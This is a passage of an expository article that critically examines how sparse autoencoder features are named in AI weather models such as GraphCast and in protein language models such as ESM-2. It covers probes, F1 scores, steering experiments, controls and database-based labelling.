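GraphCast represents the weather internally on a mesh that covers the globe. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and each of six refinement steps divides every triangle into four. This gives 40,962 nodes, about 110 km apart. An encoder turns the weather near each node into 512 numbers, 16 layers let connected nodes exchange information, and a decoder turns the result back into fields such as wind, temperature and humidity.

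The SAE takes its input from layer 8, halfway through the model. Each feature has one activation per node, so its activations at any given time form a map of the world. When naming a feature, a single input is one node at one time.

### How feature 3243 got its name

MacMillan and Ouellette started from the concept instead of the top-activating examples. They used a dataset in which people had outlined tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking events on weather maps, and transferred the outlines for 2019 to 2021 to the mesh. For each feature, they then trained a tiny classifier, called a probe, to estimate the probability that a node lies inside a cyclone:

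$$p = \sigma(a\alpha + b)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the feature's activation at the node, $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. With only one input, fitting the probe amounts to choosing an activation threshold. Feature 3243 had the highest F1 score, 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

Nodes outside the labelled storms outnumbered those inside by about 10,000 to 1. The feature's F1 score is 0.48. If precision and recall are equal, 52% of the nodes that activate the feature lie outside a labelled storm, and the feature misses 52% of the nodes inside one. A recall of 1 and a precision of 0.32 would give the same F1.

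Accuracy would hide these errors. Among 10,001 nodes, one of them in a storm, we would expect 0.52 false alarms and 0.52 misses, for an accuracy of 99.99%. A feature that never activated would make one error instead of 1.04, so it would score slightly higher.

An F1 of 0.48 is still high for something so rare, because marking every node as a storm would give only 0.0002. Many of the errors may also be at the edges of storms. Suppose a labelled storm covers a 3 × 3 block of nodes, and the feature activates on a block of the same size, one node too far north and one too far east. The blocks share four nodes, so F1 is 0.44, even though the feature has found the storm.

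The outlines may be imprecise too. ClimateNet, another collection of labelled storms, contains weather maps that several experts labelled very differently. Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, trained networks to reproduce ClimateNet's labels. Their best IoU for cyclones was about 0.36, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.53. The two datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a single feature in a model trained without storm labels seems to do nearly as well as a network trained with them.

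### The same search with new autoencoders

The result doesn't depend on one particular SAE. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five new SAEs on layer 8 from different random starting points. They compared the features with official records of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, computing F1 separately for each moment. The best feature's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five SAEs.

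In one SAE, the best feature led the runner-up by only 0.027, so it isn't always clear which feature should get the name. Feature numbers also identify features only within a single SAE. Feature 1710 is one of the four best cyclone matches in one of Liu and colleagues' SAEs, while feature 1710 in MacMillan and Ouellette's SAE follows Arctic sea ice.

"Tropical cyclone" may be slightly too broad a name. When Liu and colleagues followed Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the best feature in their main SAE activated only weakly while the storm was forming. Its F1 reached 0.846 on 1 September, when Dorian was well organised, and the activation faded before the storm was over. "Well-developed tropical cyclone" would fit this pattern better.

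The name may also refer to the wrong time. From layer 8 onwards, the best features matched the cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. A storm moving at 18 km/h covers 108 km in six hours, or about one mesh spacing. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, so it makes sense that later layers already represent the forecast position.

### A cyclone, or just rotation?

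MacMillan and Ouellette themselves suggest that feature 3243 might simply activate when vorticity, the local spin of the air, passes a threshold at mid-latitudes. In that case, GraphCast might have no separate representation of a tropical cyclone.

The large winter storms of the North Atlantic and North Pacific also spin, but they aren't tropical cyclones. A feature that responded to any strong rotation should activate there too. Averaged over three years, the map of feature 3243's activation closely matched the map of labelled cyclones, which counts against the explanation that it responds to any strong rotation. But the feature could still be responding to strong rotation over warm water, which would produce much the same map.

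Two kinds of input would help to separate the names:

| Input | "Tropical cyclone" | "Strong rotation" | "Strong rotation over warm water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storm over cold water | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Tropical cyclone with its winds unchanged but its warm, moist core replaced by ordinary air | Weak or inactive | Active | Active |

Recorded weather contains plenty of winter storms, but for the second test a researcher would have to edit GraphCast's input, much as MAIA edited a bow tie into a picture. No real storm looks like the edited input, so the researcher would have to interpret the result with some caution.

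Another option is to look at the feature's effect on physical fields. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) uses a model's decoder to turn the activations of earlier layers into these fields. Decoding layer 8 with and without feature 3243 might show whether the feature adds only wind or also warmth and moisture, although a model's design doesn't guarantee that its decoder will work on earlier layers.

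### Steering Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette tested the feature's effects by steering it during forecasts of Hurricane Ida. They started GraphCast from the weather at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, as Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly, and ran it for 40 steps, or ten days. At every step, they multiplied the feature's activation by $1 + \gamma$. They left the part of the layer that the SAE fails to rebuild unchanged, so the edit at node $i$ amounts to

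$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \gamma\,\alpha_i\,d$$

where $v_i$ is the list of 512 activations, $\alpha_i$ is the feature's activation and $d$ is its direction. They tried $\gamma$ = −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

As expected, higher settings produced stronger winds and lower central pressure, and lower settings produced weaker storms. At 0.5 the storm grew out of control and became physically unrealistic. At the other settings it kept roughly the same path and weakened over land, as it should. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

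This is good evidence that the feature affects the strength of GraphCast's storms. But the formula limits what the experiment could show. The edit changes nothing where $\alpha_i$ is zero, so it could not have created a cyclone in calm weather, and its effect had to begin near the storm, where the feature was active.

Up to 32 features are active at each node, so many features besides 3243 were active inside Ida. MacMillan and Ouellette report no test in which they steered one of those other features. If amplifying a "heavy rain" or "warm sea" feature inside Ida strengthened the storm just as much, the result of steering feature 3243 would be little evidence for its name.

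### Checking the steered storm against physics

MacMillan and Ouellette also checked whether the steered forecasts obeyed physical laws. Mass continuity requires air that flows into a region to flow out. Hydrostatic balance requires the upward push of pressure to match the weight of the air. Both approximately held at moderate steering settings when averaged over the forecast.

The third check applies specifically to storms like cyclones. Around the eye, the slope of a pressure surface should balance the forces that come from the circling wind:

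$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta$$

Here $Z$ is the height of the pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ the wind speed around it, $g$ gravity and $f$ a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. At 29° north and 50 km from the eye, a wind of 50 m/s requires the surface to rise by about 5.5 m per kilometre, and a wind of 60 m/s requires 7.8 m. If steering had made the wind 20% faster without making the slope about 42% steeper, the storm would have failed the check.

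The steered storms passed at intermediate settings. This wasn't an obvious result, because leading AI weather models can struggle with the wind patterns inside storms, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*.

However, passing this test doesn't rule out the rival name. The balance links wind and pressure in any vortex, so a feature that only increased rotation should produce the same match if GraphCast has learned the link. The eight layers after the edit, all trained to produce realistic weather, may also turn a crude edit into a balanced storm. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge this possibility, which they call self-repair.

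### Other features strengthen storms too

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) steered other features from the same SAE. They had named feature 3316 "low-level vorticity" and feature 2401 "convection" by measuring which weather variables were unusual where each feature activated. They based the name "convection" on rising air, but air also rises over mountains and along weather fronts, so "ascent" would be a safer name.

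They ran four-day forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones. Within 1,500 km of each storm's starting position, they changed a feature's activation $f$ to

$$f' = f + (\alpha - 1)\max(f - f_{\text{normal}},\,0)$$

where $f_{\text{normal}}$ is its usual value at that place and time of year without a storm, and $\alpha$ is now the strength of the intervention. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the storm's contribution to the feature.

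| Feature returned to its storm-free level | Median loss of deepening |
|---|---|
| "Low-level vorticity" | 3.0 hPa |
| "Convection" | 2.5 hPa |
| Control features | Less than 0.1 hPa |

Amplifying the vorticity feature threefold made all seven forecasts more accurate, mostly by making the predicted storms deeper, meaning stronger and with lower central pressure. A feature named for rotation therefore passes much the same steering test as the one named "tropical cyclone", so the test can't show which name suits feature 3243.

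The controls in this experiment are weaker than they appear. Gu and Last chose control features that are active about as often worldwide as the convection group, but inside the storms these features reached only about 2% of the group's activation. If they had the same effect per unit of activation, we would expect them to remove about 2% of 2.5 hPa, or 0.05 hPa, which is within the reported result. Better controls would be features that are strongly active in a storm but unrelated to its strength, or random directions of the same size. Gu and Last ran random directions only for the convection group and left them out of this comparison.

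Because of names like these, a forecaster might turn up "convection" whenever GraphCast underestimates a storm. Doing so cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51% when the best setting for each storm was chosen in hindsight. When Gu and Last instead chose each storm's setting using the other six storms, the median error was 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa of the unmodified forecasts. For Typhoon Haishen, the error rose from 4.87 to 12.88 hPa. The vorticity feature lowered the median error to 2.54 hPa, but a simple statistical correction of the forecast pressure lowered it to 2.28 hPa without changing the model.

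### "Sea ice" in a model without ice data

MacMillan and Ouellette also looked for features with a strong yearly cycle. Two of these, feature 1710 in the Arctic and feature 1437 in the Antarctic, follow the extent of sea ice over the year. GraphCast receives no data on ice, so the researchers suggest that it infers the ice from the weather.

That may be true, but a match over the year is weak evidence for it. Almost everything near the poles has a yearly cycle, including air temperature, which GraphCast does receive. Two smooth yearly cycles that peak $\tau$ days apart have a correlation of

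$$r = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\tau}{365}\right)$$

because the average product of the two waves over a year is half this cosine, and each wave has a variance of one half. Cycles that peak 30 days apart therefore still correlate at about 0.87. Arctic sea ice is most extensive in about March, some weeks after the coldest part of winter. A feature that responded to cold air would appear to track the ice closely.

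A better test would compare departures from the seasonal norm. Liu and colleagues give a suitable recipe, which they used for air pressure. To get the norm for a date, they average over many years, using all days within 30 days of that date, with weights

$$w(d) = 1 - \left(\frac{d}{31}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the distance in days. The date itself gets a weight of 1, a day two weeks away about 0.8, and a day 30 days away only 0.06. A researcher could compute norms like this for the feature and for the ice, subtract them, and correlate what remains.

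Suppose the feature and the ice extent each follow a yearly wave of amplitude 5, with peaks 30 days apart, plus unrelated random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The waves each have a variance of 12.5 and correlate at 0.87, and the random part adds a variance of 1, so the raw correlation is 12.5 × 0.87 / 13.5, or about 0.81. Once we subtract the seasonal norms, the correlation falls to zero. If the feature really followed the ice, it should also be unusually low in years with unusually little ice.

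This still wouldn't quite show that the name is right. The Arctic has warmed and lost ice over the decades, so the departures of temperature and ice share a trend, which the researcher should also remove. Even without the trend, warm years tend to have less ice. The feature's map could help distinguish ice from temperature, because the ice may retreat early in one sea and late in another. A "sea ice" feature should follow the ice edge in each sea more closely than it follows air temperature.

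MacMillan and Ouellette claim only a correlation and say that a fuller account would need a causal analysis. People can easily repeat the phrase "sea-ice feature" without that qualification.

### Rhythms that appear without training

Many other features in GraphCast rise and fall daily or yearly. One activates over deserts in the early morning, another over rain forests during the day, and another along the belt of heavy rain near the equator. MacMillan and Ouellette found peaks at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year.

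The shorter periods may come from measuring rhythm by averaging each feature's activation over the whole globe. A feature that responds to winter winds near the poles will activate in the northern winter and, six months later, in the southern winter. Its global average then peaks twice a year, although each place has only one winter, so a name such as "half-yearly cycle" would mostly describe an effect of the averaging.

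The untrained-model control also produced daily and seasonal rhythms. MacMillan and Ouellette compared the 20 most active features from each model by eye. The trained model's features looked much more like weather patterns, while the untrained model's mainly activated over particular regions. This suggests that training matters, but it doesn't test whether any single feature is named correctly. A stricter control would search the untrained model for the feature that best matches Arctic ice extent. If that feature matched as well as feature 1710 does, then feature 1710's match would not show that GraphCast had learned anything about ice. The same search with the storm outlines would show how much of the 0.48 comes from training and how much from the weather data.

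The names of regional features, such as "rain forest", can also mislead. The "rain forest" feature activates mainly in the Amazon, but also strongly in Indonesia and Africa. A feature that responded to those places regardless of their climate would look the same on a map of average activation. Richards and Balan, in *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder*, found that another weather model, Microsoft's Aurora, clearly separates land from sea internally, so information about place is available to such features.

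### Features locked to the mesh

Some features activate on the same pattern of mesh nodes almost regardless of the weather, probably because of how GraphCast's mesh is built. Nodes from the original icosahedron and the early refinement steps keep their long-range connections, while later nodes have only short ones. The two kinds of node therefore handle different information, but the SAE encodes them all the same way.

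Gu and Last tested for this by rotating the weather. They shifted all the atmospheric inputs east or west by a fixed angle, which moves every storm and leaves the mesh where it is. For each feature they computed

$$s = \text{corr}(\text{rotated}, \text{stays}) - \text{corr}(\text{rotated}, \text{follows})$$

The first term compares the activations after rotation with the original ones at the same nodes. The second compares them with the original ones at the places the weather has moved to. Gu and Last classed six features as locked to the mesh because their $s$ was at least 0.5 at all five angles tested, from 45° to 270°.

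MacMillan and Ouellette call such features "spurious". The term is fair if someone has given them a weather name, but GraphCast's forecasts may still depend on them. When Gu and Last ablated one of the six, the error in a standard measure of the upper atmosphere rose by 1.50 m, or 19%, two days into the forecast. Ablating an ordinary feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. Several of the other locked features had much smaller effects when ablated.

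The 19% could arise even if the feature carries no information about the weather. If a feature is always active at the same nodes at about the same level, later layers will have adapted to that constant input, and setting it to zero gives them an input they never received in training. Replacing the activation at each node with its long-term average would test this. If the error stayed low, GraphCast's forecasts would depend on the feature's average level at each node but not on its variation.

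### Atmospheric rivers and blocking

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of air that carries large amounts of water vapour. According to *GraphCast* (2022), these bands carry most of the vapour that moves towards the poles across the mid-latitudes. Forecasters measure their strength by vapour transport, which combines humidity with wind through the whole depth of the atmosphere.

MacMillan and Ouellette also found features that match atmospheric rivers, but the SAEs added little over single neurons. The best single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, and one of the SAEs did worse. They suggest that atmospheric rivers may be easy to detect because the rivers are closely linked to the amount of vapour in the air, which GraphCast receives as humidity.

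It is therefore unclear whether these features deserve a name more specific than "moist air". In one event off the west coast of the United States, MacMillan and Ouellette show that feature 1820 follows vapour transport more closely than it follows moisture alone. That favours "strong vapour transport" over "moist air", but it doesn't show that the feature activates only when the vapour forms a long, narrow band. Tropical cyclones also combine very moist air with strong wind, so a researcher could check whether the feature activates on them. If it does, "atmospheric river" is too narrow a name.

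None of the SAEs tested yielded a convincing feature for atmospheric blocking, in which an area of high pressure stalls and diverts the usual flow of weather around it, often for days. The best F1 was 0.1. One possible reason is that GraphCast's input covers only two moments six hours apart, which isn't enough to tell a stalled system from one that is about to move on. GraphCast may also represent blocking with several features together, or in another layer, so the result doesn't show that the model doesn't represent blocking.

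### A "European heatwave" and a "typhoon"

Cheon (2026) named features in SONNY, a smaller weather model, in *Beyond Linear Superposition*. Cheon used KAN-SAE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in which each feature learns its own curve for turning its input into an activation, instead of the fixed rule that all features share in a standard SAE. Without using weather labels, Cheon looked for features whose average activation was concentrated in a small part of the map.

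| Test | "European heatwave" (F590) | "Typhoon" (F831) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the position of real events | Yes | Yes |
| Steered | Yes, on five days of one heatwave | No |
| Compared with steering other features | No | No |
| Precision and recall across ordinary weather | No | No |

F590 is active over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. Cheon added the feature's direction to SONNY's activations from 25 to 29 June. At the strongest setting, the 24-hour forecast for Europe became 1.42 °C warmer on average, and more than 3 °C warmer in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. Forecast temperatures elsewhere barely changed.

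So F590 can warm a forecast for western Europe. It is less clear whether it represents a heatwave, because every steered day was already part of one. The label "warm air over western Europe" fits the result equally well, and "western Europe in summer" might too. Selecting features that are concentrated in one area also favors features tied to a place. It would be useful to test F590 on a mild spell in January, an ordinary week in July and a heatwave on another continent.

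Cheon also found that the warming was almost exactly proportional to the strength of steering, and took this as a sign that F590 encodes the intensity of a heatwave. But most smooth functions are nearly linear over a small enough range, so many other directions might give an equally linear response. Steering along a few of them would show whether F590's response is unusual.

There is less evidence for F831. The paper's abstract says that steering confirmed the typhoon feature, but all the steering experiments in the paper are on F590. The name is based on where F831 activates. Its peak was within 3° of the centre Cheon gives for Typhoon Mangkhut on 14 September 2018, and its activation was concentrated on other typhoon days as well. However, Cheon places the storm at 138.2° east, and Mangkhut struck Luzon, near 122° east, late that same day, so either the date or the position must be wrong.

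F831 could also respond to the warm western Pacific in late summer, with or without a storm. If it tracked typhoons, its activation would move with each one and be absent when there was none. An easy test would be to record F831 on September days without a typhoon.

### What trained storm detectors rely on

Radke and colleagues studied networks trained to mark cyclones and atmospheric rivers, so the names of the outputs were fixed in advance. They wanted to know whether the networks found storms for physically sensible reasons. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from an output and divides the credit for it among the inputs, giving negative credit to inputs that count against that output.

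They found mostly plausible patterns. For cyclones, the networks relied on compact peaks of moisture and circular winds. For atmospheric rivers, they relied on long moist bands and eastward winds. Radke and colleagues also retrained one network, CGNet, with fewer inputs:

| Inputs | IoU, cyclones | IoU, atmospheric rivers |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture, two wind components and sea-level pressure | 0.352 | 0.404 |
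| Moisture and two wind components | 0.354 | 0.410 |
| Moisture and eastward wind | 0.338 | 0.404 |
| Moisture only | 0.304 | 0.398 |

A network can therefore match the experts' outlines nearly as well without any information about rotation or pressure. If moisture alone is enough to score nearly as well, a good score can't show that a cyclone feature such as feature 3243 represents anything more than a compact patch of moist air.

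One finding about CGNet resembles the problem MacMillan and Ouellette raised about rotation. The wind blows in opposite directions on either side of any cyclone's centre. In CGNet, this pattern counted against an atmospheric river, even at mid-latitude cyclones, which often accompany atmospheric rivers. Radke and colleagues think the network had learned to associate the pattern with tropical cyclones and could not use it to distinguish them from mid-latitude ones.

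The explanation method also made CGNet appear to make no use of moisture levels near the global average when detecting atmospheric rivers, which made no physical sense. The researchers had rescaled the inputs so that the average became zero, and the method assigns each input importance in proportion to its value times a weight. An input of zero therefore gets zero importance, however much the network depends on it. When the researchers added 10 to all the rescaled values and retrained the network, the gap in importance near the average disappeared, while detection scores stayed about the same.

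## Protein features named from a database

Protein researchers have expert labels for hundreds of concepts, marked along the sequences of hundreds of thousands of proteins, while the weather researchers had expert outlines for only three kinds of event. With this many labels, a program can name thousands of protein features in one pass. Researchers who study DNA and single-cell models use databases in much the same way. But a search that large will match some features to labels for the wrong reason, and the database has gaps.

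### What ESM-2 learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, made from 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, learns from sequences alone. During training, the model receives sequences with some amino acids hidden and estimates how likely each kind is at each hidden position. In collagen, for example, every third amino acid is glycine, so the model can use the surrounding amino acids to work out whether a hidden one is glycine.

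ESM-2 is trained without labels such as "binding site", but it can still learn signs of binding sites, because the amino acids that hold a metal atom in place rarely change during evolution. It can also predict missing amino acids by recognising a protein's family, the group of proteins that share an ancestor and therefore have similar sequences. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that such models mostly store evolutionary patterns of this kind and have learned little of the underlying physics. A feature that seems to detect a binding site may therefore be detecting a protein family instead.

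### How InterPLM assigns names

Simon and Zou trained their SAEs on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million weights and six layers of 320 neurons. Each SAE has 10,240 features, and each feature has one activation per amino acid.

The names come from Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that experts curate by hand. An entry may mark one amino acid as an active site, where a reaction takes place, or a stretch of 200 amino acids as a domain, a part of the protein with its own structure or function. Simon and Zou sampled 50,000 proteins and used 433 concepts. For each feature-concept pair, they tried five activation thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1. They counted a pair as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on both the 25,000 proteins used to choose the threshold and the 25,000 held back.

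| | SAE features | Neurons | SAE features, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches, best layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Different concepts matched, best layer | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The last column is a version of the untrained-model control. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the result. These SAEs had no features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds that each matched a single kind of amino acid. So a feature named for a domain is probably evidence that ESM-2 has learned something, but a feature named "glycine" is not.

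The gap between 2,548 and 46 partly reflects layer size, since each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. The counts are 25% of the 10,240 features and 14% of the 320 neurons. Even 25% may be too high, because Simon and Zou say elsewhere that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features in any layer, or fewer than 2,048. The 2,548 figure probably counts feature-concept pairs, as their methods section describes, so a feature that matches two concepts counts twice. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence that SAEs help.

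SAE features don't help with every concept. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) scores several kinds of unit on the same annotations. For active sites in the smallest ESM-2 model, neurons at two points in the network averaged 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0.69 for SAE features. For the short sequences that direct a protein to one part of the cell, SAE features did slightly better, with 0.94 compared with 0.93 and 0.91 for the neurons.

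The number of names also depends on the model and the SAE. Reviewers on PREreview, a public review site for preprints, asked why Simon and Zou studied only the smallest model. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) applied the same scoring to a model with 3 billion weights and matched 233 of 476 concepts. With the smallest model, it matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of SAE, although its SAEs had twice as many features as Simon and Zou's.

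### One active amino acid can count as a whole domain

Feature 7653 activates on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a part of certain enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The domain is hundreds of amino acids long. Counted by amino acid, the feature has perfect precision but a recall of 0.011, and so an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou thought this penalised specific features too heavily, so they counted precision by amino acid and recall by annotated region:

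$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside the annotation}}{\text{all active amino acids}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{annotated regions with at least one active amino acid}}{\text{all annotated regions}}$$

Feature 7653 activates somewhere in each of the 45 domains in the test set, so its recall rises to 1 and its F1 also rises.

This is a sensible way to find features related to a domain. But the score is now the same for "tyrosine recombinase domain" and "two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain", although the first name covers about a hundred times as many amino acids. Extending a label over more of the protein can't lower the score, so it fails in the same way as precision did when Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels. An InterPLM name is best read as "something inside this region".

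An F1 cut-off of 0.5 also allows names that are too narrow. A feature with a recall of 1 passes with a precision of just over one third, so nearly two thirds of the amino acids that activate it can lie outside the named region. Three features in one cluster got the name "TBDR beta-barrel", after a barrel-shaped channel in the outer membrane of some bacteria. Their F1 scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou found that the first is specific to these channels, while the other two respond to beta barrels in general. "Beta barrel" would therefore be a better name for the third, whose precision is only 0.44 if its recall is perfect.

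Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated both precision and recall by amino acid in the same small model. They accepted a pair if either was above 0.8, and 133 pairs passed on precision and 262 on recall. They give the total as 395, the sum of the two, so apparently no pair passed on both. The counts varied greatly with the activation threshold, from 4 on precision and 262 on recall at the lowest threshold to 133 and 61 at the highest.

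### Descriptions for the remaining features

Most features match no Swiss-Prot concept, so Simon and Zou had a general AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe a random sample of 1,200. For each feature, Claude received the database entries of about 40 proteins, the feature's highest activation in each and the amino acids where it occurred. Claude then wrote a description and used it to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

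That is a good result, but the test only measures which proteins activate a feature, not where in the protein it activates. Claude could also use each protein's name and family, so a description that named the right family but the wrong site could score as well as one that named the right site.

Feature 1503 has two labels that refer to different parts of a protein. The name taken from Swiss-Prot, "TBDR beta-barrel", had an F1 of 0.998. Claude described the feature as activating on the loops outside the cell where these channels bind their cargo, and that description had a correlation of 0.73. The annotated region may well include both the barrel and its loops, and neither score depends on which part is active. Plotting the activation along a few sequences would probably show which part it is.

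### Four million comparisons

Testing 10,240 features against about 400 concepts means testing about 4.1 million pairs. If every pair were unrelated and the test passed one in 1,000, about 4,100 pairs would pass by chance, more than the number of matches Simon and Zou report.

Testing the pairs again on held-out proteins should remove most of the chance matches. A pair that passed by luck has no advantage on new proteins, so only about four of those 4,100 (one in 1,000) should pass again. Nearly all the real matches should pass again.

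Reaching an F1 above 0.5 by luck is also much harder than passing a 1-in-1,000 test by luck. If a concept covers 0.1% of all amino acids, a feature that activates at random has a precision of about 0.001, and its F1 can't exceed 0.002 even with perfect recall. For random activation to reach an F1 of 0.5, the concept would have to cover at least a third of all amino acids.

The more serious risk is a wrong name based on a match that isn't random. Suppose 40 closely related enzymes share an odd stretch of sequence right beside a metal-binding site, and the database labels the part of the chain containing both as one region. A feature that responds to the odd stretch would be named "metal-binding region". Simon and Zou split their proteins at random, so about 20 of the enzymes would land in each half, and the chance that all 40 land in the same half is about two in a trillion. The feature would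 therefore pass on the held-out proteins too, because they include relatives of the proteins that suggested the name, with the same odd stretch beside the same binding site.

### A binding site or a protein family?

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, separate generic features from family-specific ones in an ESM-2 model with 650 million weights. A feature counts as family-specific if, at some threshold, its activation predicts membership in a particular protein family with an F1 score above 0.7. They ran this test on Swiss-Prot proteins, grouped at a cut-off of 30% sequence identity (the share of amino acids that match when two sequences are lined up) so that near copies would not dominate.

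One family-specific feature activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and similar antibiotics. It barely activates on similar helices in other proteins, so "helix" would be much too broad a name. A generic feature, by contrast, responds to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, in proteins of many families. Family-specific features were most common in the early to middle layers, and became more common when the SAE had more features or allowed fewer to be active at once. The choice of SAE therefore affects how often a family-specific feature could be given too broad a name.

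Suppose a feature detects zinc-binding sites in only one protein family, family A. It activates at 95% of that family's sites, and 5% of its activations are false alarms. Each site is a single amino acid, so both ways of counting recall give the same result. The table shows the scores for the name "zinc-binding site" on two collections of 1,000 sites.

| Sites in family A | Sites in other families | Precision | Recall | F1 |
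|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 700 | 300 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The feature is the same in both rows. In the first collection, high precision with low recall is a correct sign that the name is too broad. In the second, most of the sites come from family A, so the name easily passes InterPLM's cut-off. Databases are uneven in this way because biologists study some families far more than others.

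To test the name, a researcher can choose it using some families and score it on others. On zinc-binding sites outside family A, this feature's recall is zero in both collections. Each family has to be entirely on one side of the split. A limit on sequence identity helps, but distant members of a family can fall below it and still end up on opposite sides. Adams and colleagues used limits of 25% to 40% when they tested how well features predict protein properties. The held-out families are unseen only during naming, since ESM-2 was almost certainly trained on members of nearly every known family.

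Two kinds of protein would separate the remaining names:

| Protein | "Zinc-binding site" | "Family A" | "Zinc-binding site in family A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other family, site intact | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Family A, site lost | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

The test in the second row uses a related protein that has lost the function, and such proteins are common in nature. The PREreview reviewers requested this test when they asked whether features named for binding sites change in non-functional relatives. They also asked how similar the proteins that activate a feature are to one another.

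Names can also come from correlates unrelated to protein families. Adams and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features and checked which features mattered most. In an early layer, the top feature for predicting helices detects proline, an amino acid that often sits at the ends of helices because it disrupts them. The top feature for disorder activates at the start of the chain, where many proteins are disordered. In a later layer, one of the top features for proteins found outside the cell activates only on cuticle proteins, which support the outer skeleton of insects. "Helix", "disorder" and "extracellular" would be poor names for these features, even though the features help predict those labels.

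### A wrong name or a missing annotation?

The score counts a feature's activation as a false alarm when the database has no label there, but Swiss-Prot marks only what someone has found and recorded. According to *Decoding functional proteome information in model organisms using protein language models*, 1,012 proteins in baker's yeast and 9,158 in the worm *C. elegans* lack at least one of three basic kinds of annotation in UniProt, even though these are two of the best-studied organisms in biology. Specialist lists are also short, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports about 350 motifs (short functional patterns) in a leading database.

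Missing annotations make precision hard to interpret. If a feature activates in 100 places and 70 have the label, its measured precision is 0.70. If 24 of the other 30 should also have been labeled, its true precision is 0.94. If only three should have been, it is 0.73, and the name is probably too narrow.

Simon and Zou followed up a few false alarms by hand. Feature 939 activates on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. InterPro, a collection of databases that identifies protein families and motifs by their sequence patterns, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. This is good evidence that the label was missing, because InterPro's patterns don't come from the feature. The listing confirms only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, but the sequence around the position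 where the feature activates also appears to match the motif.

The evidence for feature 9046 is weaker. It activates next to known binding sites in one enzyme. Simon and Zou suggest that other enzymes have binding sites at the corresponding places, but say this needs further validation.

The PREreview reviewers asked why the Nudix protein had no label. They also asked whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have suggested the Nudix label, and whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already had it. These questions matter a lot if the claim is that ESM-2 has discovered something, but less for the feature's name, since a label from BLAST would also show that the apparent false alarm was a correct detection.

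Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated the search in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. They compared features with more than 20 sources of annotation and found at least 491 missing topology labels from CATH, a database that sorts protein domains by shape. Topology is how the parts of a domain are arranged and connected.

Their main independent evidence is structural. For each feature, they lined up the three-dimensional shapes of the regions that activate it and checked whether the shapes match. An unlabelled region with the same shape as the labelled ones directly supports a label that describes shape. It gives much weaker support to a label that describes function, because proteins with the same fold can do different jobs.

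The check's independence from ESM-2 depends on where the shapes come from. Laboratory measurements don't use ESM-2. AlphaFold is a different model, although it also relies on evolutionary patterns. ESMFold predicts shapes from ESM-2's own activations, so if ESM-2 represents one kind of protein as another, the feature and the predicted shape could both be wrong in the same way.

Silberg and colleagues also found 615 features whose active regions have consistent shapes in unannotated proteins from environmental samples, and used them to match at least 8,077 of these proteins to known ones. The other 9,625 features did not pass that test, so only a small share are reliable enough for annotation.

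### What a later release could show

The researcher could also check the predictions against a later release of the database. They would publish a dated list of the 491 predicted labels, then count how many the database has added. Suppose that after two years, curators have classified 50 of these regions and given 45 of them the predicted topology. Suppose also that the same topology appears in only two of 50 other newly classified regions, which were unlabelled at the start and did not activate the feature. This difference would strongly support the predictions. The other 441 predictions would remain unresolved, because a missing label may only mean that no curator has examined the region.

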